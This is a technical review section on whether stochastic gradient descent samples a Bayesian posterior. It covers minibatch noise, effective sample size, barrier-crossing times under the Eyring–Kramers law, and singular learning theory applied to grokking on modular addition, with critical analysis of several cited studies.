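The equations that explain the steps in linear networks leave out minibatch noise, which is the main theoretical reason to expect SGD to behave like Bayesian inference. If this noise had the same strength in every direction and at every point in weight space, a long enough run would sample from a tempered posterior.

### From batch noise to a posterior

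The gradient on a batch of B examples equals the full gradient plus a random error. Suppose this error is Gaussian with variance σ²/B in every direction, where σ² is the variance of the gradient between single examples, and that σ² is the same at all weights. If the learning rate η is small, the weights approximately follow

dw = −η∇L dt + (ησ/√B) dZ

where t counts training steps and Z is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The gradient pulls the weights downhill and the noise spreads them out. The probability density p of the weights stops changing when the downhill flow, ηp∇L, cancels the diffusion, (η²σ²/2B)∇p. This happens when

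p(w) ∝ exp(−2BL(w)/(ησ²))

A posterior with a flat prior is proportional to exp(−nL). SGD would therefore sample a posterior with an effective sample size of 2B/(ησ²). This is 8,000 examples if σ² = 1 and the settings are those of Chen and colleagues' first group of runs, B = 20 and η = 0.005.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, use this idea to sample from posteriors with ordinary SGD. They assume that the run stays near one minimum, where the loss is a quadratic bowl with a positive-definite matrix of second derivatives A, and that the noise there has a constant covariance C. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

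AΣ + ΣA = (η/B)C

Mandt and colleagues derive the learning rate that brings this Gaussian closest to the posterior for n examples. Solving their formula for n gives 2B/(ησ²) again, where σ² is now the average noise variance over all directions. In a linear regression on wine quality data, the measured covariance of the SGD weights closely matched the prediction.

In the same theory, momentum lowers the effective sample size. If each step keeps 90% of the previous step's velocity, the effective sample size falls from 8,000 examples to 800.

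The result applies within a single valley. Mandt and colleagues point out that the time to leave a valley typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so a run can look stationary around one local minimum. They also write that their assumptions often fail in the early search phase, when the run is still approaching a minimum. But the run settles into one valley rather than another during that phase.

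SGLD avoids some of these problems by adding its own noise. To sample the posterior for n examples, it adds Gaussian noise with variance 2η/n at each step, and the minibatches contribute variance η²σ²/B. The ratio of minibatch noise to added noise is n divided by SGD's effective sample size, so SGLD is accurate only when the learning rate is small enough to keep this ratio close to zero. For example, with n = 1,000 and an effective sample size of 8,000, SGLD would sample as if n were 889.

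### The sample size during a run

At a constant learning rate, the effective sample size stays at 8,000 from the first training step to the 225,000th, so training does not take the network through posteriors for larger and larger n. In the toy model of superposition, the posterior for 8,000 examples favours the 6-gon over all other known phases, so it can't explain why runs first linger near the 4-gon.

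Those runs also used only 1,000 different examples, so a stationary density of exp(−8,000L), where L is the loss on that training set, counts each example eight times. This amplifies chance features of the sample, which a posterior for 8,000 separate examples would average out.

Before a run becomes stationary, a single n may not describe it. Suppose many runs start from a standard normal distribution in a quadratic valley with curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, with the noise settings above. After 900 steps, their spread matches a posterior for about 4,000 examples in the steep direction and about 9 in the shallow one. Elliott and colleagues' correspondence, which multiplies the number of steps by the batch size, would give 18,000 for both.

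Lowering the learning rate η from 0.005 to 0.0005 raises the effective sample size from 8,000 to 80,000, and a tenfold increase in batch size has the same effect. A slow enough decay in η could in principle take SGD through the posterior's transitions in order. With B = 20 and σ² = 1, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.005 would raise the effective sample size from 400 to 8,000. It would pass 601, where the 5-gon and the 6-gon are predicted to swap, at η ≈ 0.067. But weaker noise also makes barriers harder to cross, so a run could stay in the 5-gon after the swap.

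A change in learning rate also changes the prior if training includes weight decay, a penalty of (κ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. The penalty acts like a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(κ × effective sample size). With κ = 0.0001, this variance is 1.25 at an effective sample size of 8,000 and 0.125 at 80,000. In the Bayesian calculations, by contrast, the prior stays fixed as n grows.

### Noise that varies with direction and position

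In practice, minibatch noise is far from equal in all directions. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) reports that the noise covariance in deep networks has a rank equal to about 1% of its dimension. It also proves that SGD's long-run density follows the training loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise the density follows a different function, and its most likely points need not be minima of the loss.

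Unequal noise can also make the weights circulate. Suppose the noise pushes mostly along a diagonal of a valley that is steeper along one axis than the other. After each push, the weights fall quickly along the steep axis and slowly along the shallow one, so they return by a different route. Pushes in either direction along the diagonal produce loops that rotate the same way. A sampler in equilibrium, such as Langevin dynamics with equal noise in all directions, has no net rotation.

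Even without circulation, the spread can have the wrong shape. If the model is correct and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, C equals A at the best weights. Mandt and colleagues' equation then gives a variance of η/(2B) in every direction, whatever the valley's curvature. With η = 0.005 and B = 20, the standard deviation is 0.011 both in a direction with curvature 1 and in one with curvature 0.01. A posterior for 8,000 examples has the same standard deviation in the steep direction but one ten times as large in the shallow direction. In this case, the spread of SGD does not depend on the valley's volume, which determines the posterior's complexity penalty.

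Mandt and colleagues show that replacing the learning rate with a matrix proportional to the inverse of C corrects the shape. This gives exact posterior samples under their assumptions, but C has an inverse only if there is noise in every direction.

The noise also changes as the weights move. In the toy model, the 5-gon's spare bias has zero gradient on every example, so its σ² is zero and the effective sample size in that direction is infinite. At the 5⁺-gon, where the same bias produces a constant guess, σ² is about 0.19 and the effective sample size is about 41,000, so no single tempered posterior fits both phases. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) likewise attributes SGD's departure from Bayesian inference to noise that varies with direction and position, and to the degeneracy of the loss.

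Noise that varies with position can pull the weights towards simple solutions. Suppose random batches multiply a weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its average stays the same, but one step of each kind shrinks the weight to 99% of its previous size, so after 1,000 steps its typical size is less than 1% of the starting value. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports that SGD often collapses to simpler subnetworks in this way, where neurons have vanished or become redundant. Such networks often have a low λ too, so SGD and the posterior can favour the same solutions for different reasons.

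In the cross example from the first section, f(x) = abx, the effect of minibatch noise depends on the labels. Gradient descent in very small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged. A step of SGD changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, where g is a number that depends on the batch, so it multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g². If the labels are all zero, g is zero everywhere on the cross, so SGD stops at the first point it reaches there. If the labels are random noise with variance 1, g never settles at zero. With squared error, inputs of variance 1, B = 20 and η = 0.005, a² − b² then halves about every 139,000 steps.

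With noisy labels, almost every run therefore ends up near the crossing. The posterior also favours the crossing, but even at a million examples more than half its mass was outside the central square. SGD here favours the most singular solution more strongly than the posterior does when the labels are noisy, but doesn't favour it at all when they are exact.

### Degenerate toy landscapes

In the 2024 post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé tested whether the endpoints of SGD follow a low-temperature (large n) posterior. They used models f(x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights. The labels were pure noise, so the best solutions have Q = 0 and the loss is Q² up to constants. The λ values below come from the volume formula.

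| Loss | λ of the competing solutions | Result for SGD |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | Almost all runs move to w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Runs drift slowly towards the origin |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | Runs stay in the valley where they start |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/4 at the origin | Runs stop when they approach the line |

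The one-weight losses test the choice between two valleys, and the two-weight losses test movement within a single connected valley. The posterior favours w₀ or the origin in every case. In the last case, the origin's only advantage is a multiplicity of 2, as on the cross.

In the first landscape, SGD's results match the posterior, but probably because its steps were too long for the steeper valley. The main experiment used w₀ = 1.8, η = 0.01 and 10,000 runs of 500 steps. Gradient descent can't settle in a valley with curvature above 2/η, which is 200 here, and the steeper valley, at −w₀, has a curvature of about 336. Its curvature reaches 200 at w₀ ≈ 1.58, close to the value of 1.6 above which Corlouer and Macé report escapes. This would also explain why they found that batch size had little effect and that steepness mattered more than the height of the barrier.

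The calculation uses the gradient formula in the post. Elsewhere the post defines the loss with an extra factor of one half, which would move the limit to 1.88. Corlouer and Macé themselves attribute the escapes to rare batches. The general effect is well known in any case. Instability limits the minima that training can find but does not restrict the posterior. Because of this limit on training, Engel, a mathematician at the University of Amsterdam, studies which global minima are stable under SGD.

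In the second landscape, batches push the weights off the line, where the loss slopes towards the origin. The weights then drift slowly towards the origin along a path that Corlouer and Macé describe as a zigzag. With η = 0.01, B = 20 and no momentum, a run that starts at distance 1 from the origin is still at about 0.91 after 5,000 steps and takes about 2.5 million steps to reach 0.1. They conjecture that SGD and the posterior agree in the limit of infinite time, but the SGD distribution after 5,000 steps did not match the posterior.

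The last landscape has no such drift, because the first derivatives of Q are zero everywhere on the line. The gradient is therefore zero for every batch, and the runs don't move even though no barrier separates them from the origin. Corlouer and Macé prove that, near the minima of models of this form, the noise covariance is proportional to the matrix of second derivatives. This means there is no noise in directions where the loss is degenerate.

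Runs get stuck, but their endpoints differ from the posterior less than that might suggest. In the third landscape, runs with starting points spread evenly between the two minima end at w₀ 60% of the time. For w₀ = 1 and a uniform prior, the posterior at 5,000 examples puts about 80% of its mass near w₀. In the fourth landscape, if the endpoints are spread evenly along the line between −1 and 1, a third of them are in its central third, which holds nearly half of the posterior mass at 5,000 examples. The posterior's preference is weak in both landscapes and grows very slowly with n, so they can't produce the enormous mismatches seen in the toy model of superposition.

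### Langevin motion along the perfect solutions

Martin Larsson's *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* describes what would happen in a single connected valley if the noise were equal in all directions. The loss must be analytic and never negative, and the run starts where the loss is zero. Larsson multiplies the gradient by a factor β, which plays the role of the effective sample size, and lets β grow without limit.

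As β grows, the weights can move only along the set of perfect solutions. Larsson groups these solutions by λ and multiplicity and derives a candidate for the limiting motion within each group. In this candidate, the weights move randomly with a pull towards more singular solutions, and the pull grows without bound as they get close. Once the weights reach a more singular group, they stay there until they reach an even more singular one.

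The pull arises because the valley along each arm of the cross widens towards the crossing, so its walls also slope slightly downhill in that direction. Noise keeps the weights at the same average height up the walls all along an arm, and the slope there pushes them towards the crossing. The pull is proportional to 1/distance from the crossing. With η = 0.005, B = 20 and σ² = 1, half of the runs that start at distance 0.74 would reach the crossing within about 316,000 steps.

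This result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary SGD. In Corlouer and Macé's second landscape, equal noise would also produce a pull proportional to 1/distance. The actual batch noise produces a pull proportional to the cube of the distance, because the noise fades near the origin along with the curvature. In the fourth landscape, Larsson's motion would carry every run to the origin, but the SGD runs didn't move along the line at all.

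Larsson notes that his methods don't immediately extend to noise proportional to the second derivatives, or to networks with non-analytic units such as ReLU. He also hasn't proved that the actual process converges to the candidate limit. Even if it does, the motion is confined to one connected set of solutions, so it can't determine which of two separate valleys a run enters.

### A posterior corrected for accessibility

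Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a correction for larger networks. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, like water seeping through soil. Low-loss weights are the pores, and λ is the dimension of the pore space. A second number, the spectral dimension dₛ, describes how quickly SGD spreads into that space.

In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. In this model it grows as t^(dₛ/2λ), which is slower when dₛ is below λ. The diffusion coefficient measured at a length scale ξ is then

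D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ)

If D is nearly constant within a region and the distribution there becomes stationary, the density is proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ scales the gradient. This is again a tempered posterior, but its temperature depends on how easily SGD can move through the region.

The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, and a λ that stays roughly constant within the region. It also replaces the direction-dependent noise with a single number. The absolute error from this replacement is small because the proof uses a learning rate small enough that the noise is close to zero in every direction. But relative to the size of the noise, the differences between directions remain, and they determine the shape of the stationary distribution.

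The temperature can't be taken literally either. Hennick and De Baerdemacker use γ = 1 to compare with the posterior and ξ = 0.5 in their main test. With these values, D is above 1 whenever diffusion is slower than normal, which would make the density flatter than a posterior for a single example. They describe the expression for D as a scaling law rather than an exact relation.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the diffusion model on several networks. For a small language model trained on simple stories, the distance the weights moved grew as t^0.33, and the power law fitted well. For two image classifiers, the exponent was only 0.004, so the predicted distance grows by about 3% over 2,000 steps. A good fit to weights that hardly move is weak evidence about diffusion. The language model's growing distance suggests that its run is not yet stationary. They prove that in their model even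 a slow steady drift would rule out a stationary distribution.

To compare SGD with the posterior, they trained 500 small ReLU networks from different starting weights on the same 512 examples. They approximated the posterior with SGLD, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of each method's solutions that fell in each cluster. The shares differed at first but agreed almost exactly after the correction, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.009.

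This test compares clusters, so it bears on the choice between regions, but the evidence is weak. The SGLD runs started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest estimated λ, and may never have reached regions that SGD missed. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also chose ξ by checking how well the corrected theory matched the SGD results. The theory gives only the density within a region where D is constant and doesn't determine how probability is divided between separate regions. The abstract limits the claim to a local steady state "(if it exists)".

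### The long run between separate valleys

In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) study which valleys SGD ends up in. They assume that the loss is smooth and grows without limit far from the origin, that its critical points form finitely many connected sets, and that some noise acts in every direction at every point. They prove that in the long run the share of time SGD spends near each set of critical points is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where E is an energy that depends on both the loss and the noise.

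The valley with the lowest energy need not have the lowest loss. Suppose that in a landscape with one weight, valley A has a loss of 0, valley B has a loss of 0.1, and the peak between them has a loss of 1. Suppose also that the noise variance is 1 around A and 0.5 around B. How readily SGD leaves a valley depends on the climb divided by the variance, which is 1 for A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for B. For small η, SGD therefore spends nearly all its time in B, while a posterior for a large number of examples would favour A.

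The theorem also can't establish whether λ makes SGD prefer one of two equally good valleys. As η shrinks, the posterior favors the valley with smaller λ by a factor that grows only as a power of 1/η, whereas the theorem describes differences that grow exponentially in 1/η. It also requires noise in every direction, but minibatch noise in deep networks is low-rank, and it vanishes at a solution that fits every example exactly.

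Azizian and colleagues also explain why the continuous-time equation at the start of this section can't determine the choice between valleys. For small η, the equation closely approximates SGD over any fixed span of time. But the time it needs to reach its stationary distribution grows exponentially as η shrinks, so approximation errors can build up before then. This growth also means that a training run may end long before its starting valley stops affecting the result.

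## How long training stays in a phase the posterior disfavours

Physicists call a state metastable if it lasts even though another state has lower free energy. A training run that stays for a long time in a phase the posterior disfavours is metastable. The difference in free energy between two phases determines how a sampler eventually divides its time between them, but the time it takes to first cross from one to the other depends mainly on the barrier between them.

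### Shares and waiting times

The standard result concerns Langevin dynamics, in which the weights move downhill while equal noise in all directions pushes them around:

dw = −∇L dt + √(2ε) dZ

Here Z is Brownian motion, t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and ε is the temperature. The inverse temperature 1/ε is the effective sample size from the previous section, which is 2B/(ησ²) for SGD with equal noise in all directions.

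Suppose the loss has two valleys, A and B, with one pass between them. The top of the pass is a saddle z, where the loss falls along one direction and rises along all the others. The barrier h is the loss at z minus the loss at the bottom of A. For small ε, the mean time a run takes to get from A to B is about

T ≈ (2π/μ) √(|det H_z| / det H_A) e^(h/ε)

H_A and H_z are the matrices of second derivatives at the bottom of A and at the saddle, and μ is the size of the downward curvature at the saddle. This formula is the Eyring–Kramers law, which Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, describes as a refinement of Arrhenius' law. Arrhenius' law gives only the exponential, not the factor in front of it.

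For example, suppose there is one weight, a barrier of 0.1, and a valley B that is 0.02 deeper than A, with all curvatures equal to 1. At temperature ε = 0.01, B eventually has exp(0.02/0.01), or about 7, times as much probability as A, and the mean wait in A is 2πe¹⁰, or about 138,000 units of time. Lowering the temperature to 0.005 raises the probability ratio to about 55 and multiplies the wait by about 22,000. With a learning rate of 0.1 and σ² = 1, batches of 5 and 10 examples produce these two temperatures, so doubling the batch size from 5 to 10 would lengthen the wait from about 1.4 million training steps to about 30 billion.

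The barrier from B back to A is 0.12, so at ε = 0.01 the wait in B is about 7 times as long as the wait in A. This equals the ratio of their shares, because in equilibrium the weights cross equally often in both directions. If both barriers were 0.05 higher, both waits would be about 148 times as long, but the shares would stay the same.

We can write the same relation with free energies. The mean wait in A is approximately M_A/C, where M_A is the integral of exp(−L/ε) over the valley. The capacity C measures how easily the weights get over the pass, and it has the same value in both directions. Since the free energy of A is F_A = −log M_A,

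log T ≈ −F_A − log C

This formula does not include the free energy of B, so a lower free energy in B doesn't make a run arrive there sooner. It does make the run stay longer once it arrives.

Samplers of the posterior have the same problem, with ε = 1/n. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues' chains moved between phases with 1,000 examples but mostly stayed where they started with 4,000. For Langevin dynamics, a barrier of only h = 0.003 would be enough to produce this change, because e^(nh) grows from about 20 at n = 1,000 to about 160,000 at n = 4,000. A similarly long escape time could also explain why SGD failed to get from the 5⁺-gon to the 6-gon.

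### Valleys with degenerate minima

The classical law fails for most neural networks, because det H_A is zero at a degenerate minimum and the predicted wait is infinite. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, prove a version that allows such minima. They assume that the loss is zero at the bottom of both valleys, and each bottom can be a whole connected set of weights. As ε goes to zero, the mean time to get from A to B is

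T ≈ C_A ε^(λ_A − d/2) (log 1/ε)^(m_A − 1) e^(h/ε)

Here d is the number of weights, and λ_A and m_A are the exponent and multiplicity in the volume formula for the valley the run leaves. The constant C_A depends on that valley's volume coefficient and on the curvatures at the saddle. For an ordinary minimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which recovers the classical law.

The new factors come from dividing the mass of the valley by the capacity of the pass. The mass is proportional to ε^λ_A (log 1/ε)^(m_A − 1), as in the free energy formula with n = 1/ε. The capacity is proportional to ε^(d/2) e^(−h/ε).

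A lower λ therefore means a longer stay. At ε = 0.001, lowering λ_A by 2 makes the stay about a million times as long if the other quantities don't change, as would raising the barrier by about 0.014. At very low temperatures, differences in barrier height matter more because the exponential grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

The time training takes to leave a solution does not depend on the λ of the solution it moves to. Suppose a memorising solution has λ = 30, a generalising one has λ = 20, and their constants are equal. At ε = 0.001, the generalising solution has 10³⁰ times as much mass. If its λ were 10, it would have 10⁶⁰ times as much, but training would take just as long to leave the memorising solution. A low λ can therefore explain why a network stays at a generalising solution, but not why it gets there.

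Wang and Zhu work out an example with two weights. One valley has a ring of perfect solutions, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the other has a single perfect solution, with λ = 1. Both valleys are equally deep, so the barrier is about 0.74 in each direction. By their formula, training stays in the ring about 37 times as long as at the single point when ε = 0.01, and about 174 times as long when ε = 0.001. These ratios use only the leading terms, and Wang and Zhu warn that logarithmic corrections can make convergence slow.

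The theorem doesn't yet apply to ordinary training. It requires equal noise in all directions, an analytic loss with periodic weights, and a saddle where no curvature is zero. Most networks break the last condition. ReLU units and units that square their input can be rescaled without changing the function, so a saddle with an active unit lies on a line of saddles and has zero curvature along it. Weight decay removes this freedom, but it also makes two equally deep valleys unlikely.

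Wang and Zhu leave degenerate saddles and realistic SGD noise to future work. They also point out that two separate valleys can represent the same function, so a crossing between them is a change in behaviour only if the networks' predictions differ.

### Grokking on modular addition

In grokking, a network memorises its training data and then trains for a long time before it generalises. When the memorising and generalising solutions have nearly equal training loss, λ and the constants determine which one the posterior prefers, but not how long the delay lasts.

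Cullen and colleagues separate these two questions in a study of addition modulo a prime number p. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. In the main experiment p = 53, which gives 2,809 possible pairs, and the training set contains 40% of them. The network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. Cullen and colleagues trained it from 100 random seeds.

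Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low for a long time. During this delay the mean estimated LLC rose to a peak. It then fell while accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply. Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler generalising one.

The sum of the second derivatives of the loss, a common measure of sharpness, peaked and fell together with the LLC during the transition, so up to that point the LLC gave little additional information. After accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling while sharpness began to rise. Because the LLC curve uses only training data, it could help detect a hidden change in a network. But the curve follows generalisation, so it can't show what caused the delay.

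The size of the estimates means little, because estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude when Cullen and colleagues changed the sampler's step size or the strength of its pull towards the starting weights. They kept these settings fixed within the experiment, so the rise and fall of the estimates is more reliable than their size.

### Whether the generalising solution has the lower λ

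Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for each solution's λ, but the formulas do not support their ranking. For the memorising solution, they assume that the weights into the hidden layer stay near their random starting values and only the output weights learn. If the width K is above 2p − 1 and far below p², λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. The upper value seems correct, because random combinations of squared units can produce any table of values for the pairs (a, b), so each extra unit adds an independent feature until K reaches p².

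For the generalising solution, their general formula for a network in which all weights can change gives λ = K(3p − 1)/2. The table lists the values for p = 53.

| Width K | Memorising, lower bound | Memorising, upper bound | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2,782.5 | 6,784 | 20,224 |
| 512 | 2,782.5 | 13,568 | 40,448 |
| 1,024 | 2,782.5 | 27,136 | 80,896 |

The generalising solution's λ is about three times the memorising solution's, even if the latter is at its upper bound. It is larger at every width covered by both formulas, because 3p − 1 is always larger than p. Taken literally, the formulas mean that the posterior prefers memorisation when the training losses and constants are equal.

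The general formula doesn't cover solutions with special structure. According to Cullen and colleagues, K_eff replaces K if such a solution uses only K_eff distinct units. At width 1,024, the generalising solution would have to use at most 343 distinct units, about a third of the width, to fall below the memorising upper bound, and at most 35 to fall below the lower bound. Other regularities among the units could also lower λ.

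They do not report K_eff for the trained networks. Their final LLC estimates grew in proportion to width, although networks of all widths generalised. They conclude that a wide network is not just the small network's solution plus redundant units. The number of distinct units therefore seems to grow with width, but the estimates don't show whether it stays below a third of the total.

The two formulas also measure different things. The memorising formula leaves out changes to the first layer, which can only raise λ. The generalising formula holds only if the loss depends on every coefficient of the network's quadratic functions, and the training set is too small for that. About 1,124 training pairs with 53 outputs each give about 59,600 numbers to fit, so at a typical perfect fit, λ for the training loss is at most half that, about 29,800.

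On the training loss, a memorising solution with λ of at least 27,136 would be close to this ceiling, while a generalising solution with enough internal structure could be well below it. Cullen and colleagues' ranking may therefore be correct for the loss that matters in grokking, but showing this would require calculating λ for both solutions on the same training set, with all weights free to change.

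Their LLC estimates can't fill this gap because they must be on a different scale from the formulas. The sampler used an effective sample size of 30, so a λ of 27,136 would mean that its noise raised the average loss by about 900. A network that always outputs zero has a squared error of only 1.

A side experiment by Lakkapragada on fitting sine waves gives another reason not to assume that memorising solutions have higher λ. A large memorising ReLU network had a lower estimated LLC than a generalising linear model built from sine and cosine functions. The two models had different architectures, so they were not phases of one posterior. But the result fits the theory, because a large network can have so many redundant weights that even a poor solution is degenerate.

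### Barrier crossing or slow drift

A long delay does not by itself show that there was a barrier. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, draw the closest connection between grokking and barriers. They study networks in which both layers learn, whereas most earlier analytical work let only one layer learn. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, either state can persist for a while past the transition point, where the other is favoured.

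*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises Rubin and colleagues' theory as a potential with two minima, one memorising and one generalising, which exchange stability as regularisation or training time increases. It also reports that their simulations showed hysteresis, meaning that the point at which the network switches depends on the direction of approach. A barrier between the minima would produce this effect, because the network would stay in the old minimum for some time after the other had become preferable.

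The same paper calls this the strongest justification for treating sudden changes in training as phase transitions. However, increasing regularisation is different from training for longer. In a standard grokking run the data and the regularisation stay fixed, so the relative free energies of the two minima do not change, and a generalising minimum that is preferable at the end of the run was already preferable at the start. An exchange of stability can explain which data sets or regularisation strengths allow grokking, but the length of the delay depends on how the weights move.

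*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers a barrier-crossing explanation and tests it on linear networks with two modes to learn. With few training examples, the training error plateaued at the best rank-one fit, while the test error stayed much higher. Both errors then fell abruptly when the network escaped to rank two. A linear network can't memorise the random part of this task, so the delay occurred without any memorising solution.

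The experiment shows that a sudden late improvement on test data doesn't require memorisation. But here the training error fell at the same time, whereas in grokking on modular addition, training accuracy is already near its maximum when the delay begins. The paper suggests that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

There may be no barrier in the network that Cullen and colleagues trained. It has 162,816 weights and was trained on about 59,600 targets. If each target removes one degree of freedom, the perfect fits form a set with about 103,000 dimensions. This count doesn't prove that the set is connected, but if it is, a path can lead from memorisation to generalisation without raising the training loss, and the Eyring–Kramers law doesn't apply.

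There is some direct evidence for such a path. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes an earlier study, which compared grokking with the slow relaxation of glass and found that generalising solutions filled a much larger volume than memorising ones. During the transition, the training loss fell steadily and the number of accessible states did not collapse. The second result is evidence against an entropic bottleneck, a narrow passage that is hard to find even though it requires no climb. Yet under ordinary training with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, the networks stayed among the memorising solutions for a long time.

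*How to explain grokking* (2024) attributes the delay between memorisation and generalisation to random motion among solutions that fit the training data perfectly. While a network memorises, its weights move steadily downhill, so the distance they cover is proportional to the number of steps. Once the loss is near zero, only noise moves them, and the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If both paths have similar lengths, generalisation takes about the square of the memorisation time. The paper compares this estimate with simulations in which memorisation took about 10³ steps and generalisation about 10⁶.

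This agreement is weak evidence, because the rule squares a number of steps, so its prediction depends on the step size. Halving the learning rate would turn 1,000 memorisation steps into 2,000, and the rule would then predict 4 million steps for generalisation instead of 1 million. The rule also assumes that random steps are as long as downhill steps, but minibatch noise usually shrinks as the network approaches a perfect fit.

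The paper's account of training set size is more useful and matches the rule that how long a run stays in a region depends on that region. Each additional example rules out some of the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, so the volume of the region where the run starts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The region near the generalising solution barely changes, since that solution also fits the new examples. The free energy difference between the two regions therefore shrinks, and the run should leave the starting region sooner.

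Rubin and colleagues also mention an account by Varma and colleagues in which the generalising solution is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network would memorise first, and the generalising solution would grow gradually until it replaced the memorising one, so the delay would not require random crossings.

Changing the noise would help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose the noise has a fixed variance and the exponent h/ε is 10 at the original settings. Halving the learning rate halves ε, so the time to cross a barrier grows by a factor of about 22,000. Each step also covers half as much time, so the number of steps grows by a factor of about 44,000. Random drift along a flat set would take about four times as many steps, and steady drift, for example under weight decay, about twice as many.

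### Does the drop in free energy predict the delay?

Lakkapragada's test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive. He also tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, again with 40% of the pairs, and 168 grokked. For each of these, he estimated the LLC before and after the transition and calculated the change in free energy. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the delay against that change.

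The line sloped downwards, which Lakkapragada describes as consistent with his hypothesis, but its low R² means it explained little of the variation in the delays.

We can't tell from the slope whether networks with larger drops in free energy took more or less time, because we don't know which sign the plot uses for the change. Lakkapragada defines the change as the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it, which is positive when the free energy falls, but he then states that the change is negative. In his formula, the delay grows with this quantity, so the predicted slope is upward if the inverse temperature is positive. He also says that a larger drop in free energy should mean a longer delay.

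Even with a clear sign, the test couldn't settle whether grokking is a barrier-crossing process. Like his test on the superposition models, it used the free-energy difference between two states, which includes the destination's free energy but not the barrier.

A linear network with one weight in each of three layers, a, b and c, shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Its loss is (1 − abc)²/2 plus a weight decay penalty (κ/2)(a² + b² + c²). Setting all three weights to zero gives a local minimum, and the network has to cross a barrier to get from there to the solution that fits the data.

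| Weight decay κ | Drop in loss | Barrier | e^(h/ε) at 1/ε = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.0005 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.0040 | 10¹⁴ |

Doubling the weight decay reduces the drop in loss by more than a third and raises the barrier eightfold, so in this family of networks a larger drop comes with a much shorter wait. In the earlier example with two valleys, deepening B without changing the pass would not change the wait. A correlation between the drop in free energy and the wait therefore depends on how the barrier varies across the sampled networks.

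The low R² isn't strong evidence against a barrier either. Crossing times are random even when the barrier is the same for every run, and at low temperature they approximately follow an exponential distribution. About 10% of runs cross in less than a tenth of the mean time, and another 10% take more than 2.3 times the mean. Crossing times for identical networks would therefore often differ by a factor of 20, and no property of the two valleys could predict these differences.

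Errors in the LLC estimates add more scatter. With about 1,124 training examples, log n is about 7, so an error of 10 in λ changes the free energy by about 70. Lakkapragada's estimates for polynomial regression suggest that such errors can be systematic, because they were lower than the true λ, which is half the number of coefficients. The sampler may have been unable to resolve very small changes in the loss. This is a more likely cause than the one he gives, which is that the inputs were restricted to a short interval, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, however short.

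Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok also distorts the relation. Some of them might have grokked with more training. Their exact delays are unknown, but each is at least as long as the time the network trained after memorising. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for data in which some waiting times have not ended when the study does, could include them.

One could train many networks at several batch sizes, with the same learning rate, to estimate the barrier without finding the pass. If the Eyring–Kramers law holds, the logarithm of the mean delay rises almost linearly with 1/ε, and the slope is the barrier height. In the example with one weight, raising 1/ε from 100 to 200 increases it by 10, giving the correct barrier of 0.1. In a real network the noise varies with direction and position, so the slope would give an effective barrier that depends on both the noise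 and the loss.

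## From posterior mass to the behaviour of one trained network

A training run can stay for a long time in a phase that the posterior disfavours, so posterior mass doesn't predict where any one run will be. It could still predict how often runs end in each phase. If two phases hold 90% and 10% of the mass, perhaps nine runs in ten end in the first. Researchers have tested this idea by counting the outcomes of up to a million runs and by replacing gradient descent with random search.

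### Counting what a million runs learn

Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each setting. The networks sorted inputs into two classes, such as even and odd handwritten digits from MNIST. In the main experiment, each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and trained on 10,000 images. Every run started from new random weights and stopped at the first epoch in which the network classified all the training images correctly. They excluded runs that never reached this point.

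Two trained networks almost never have the same weights, so the researchers compared functions. They defined a function as the list of labels a network gives to 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) such lists, and a network of this size could produce any of them while still fitting the training images.

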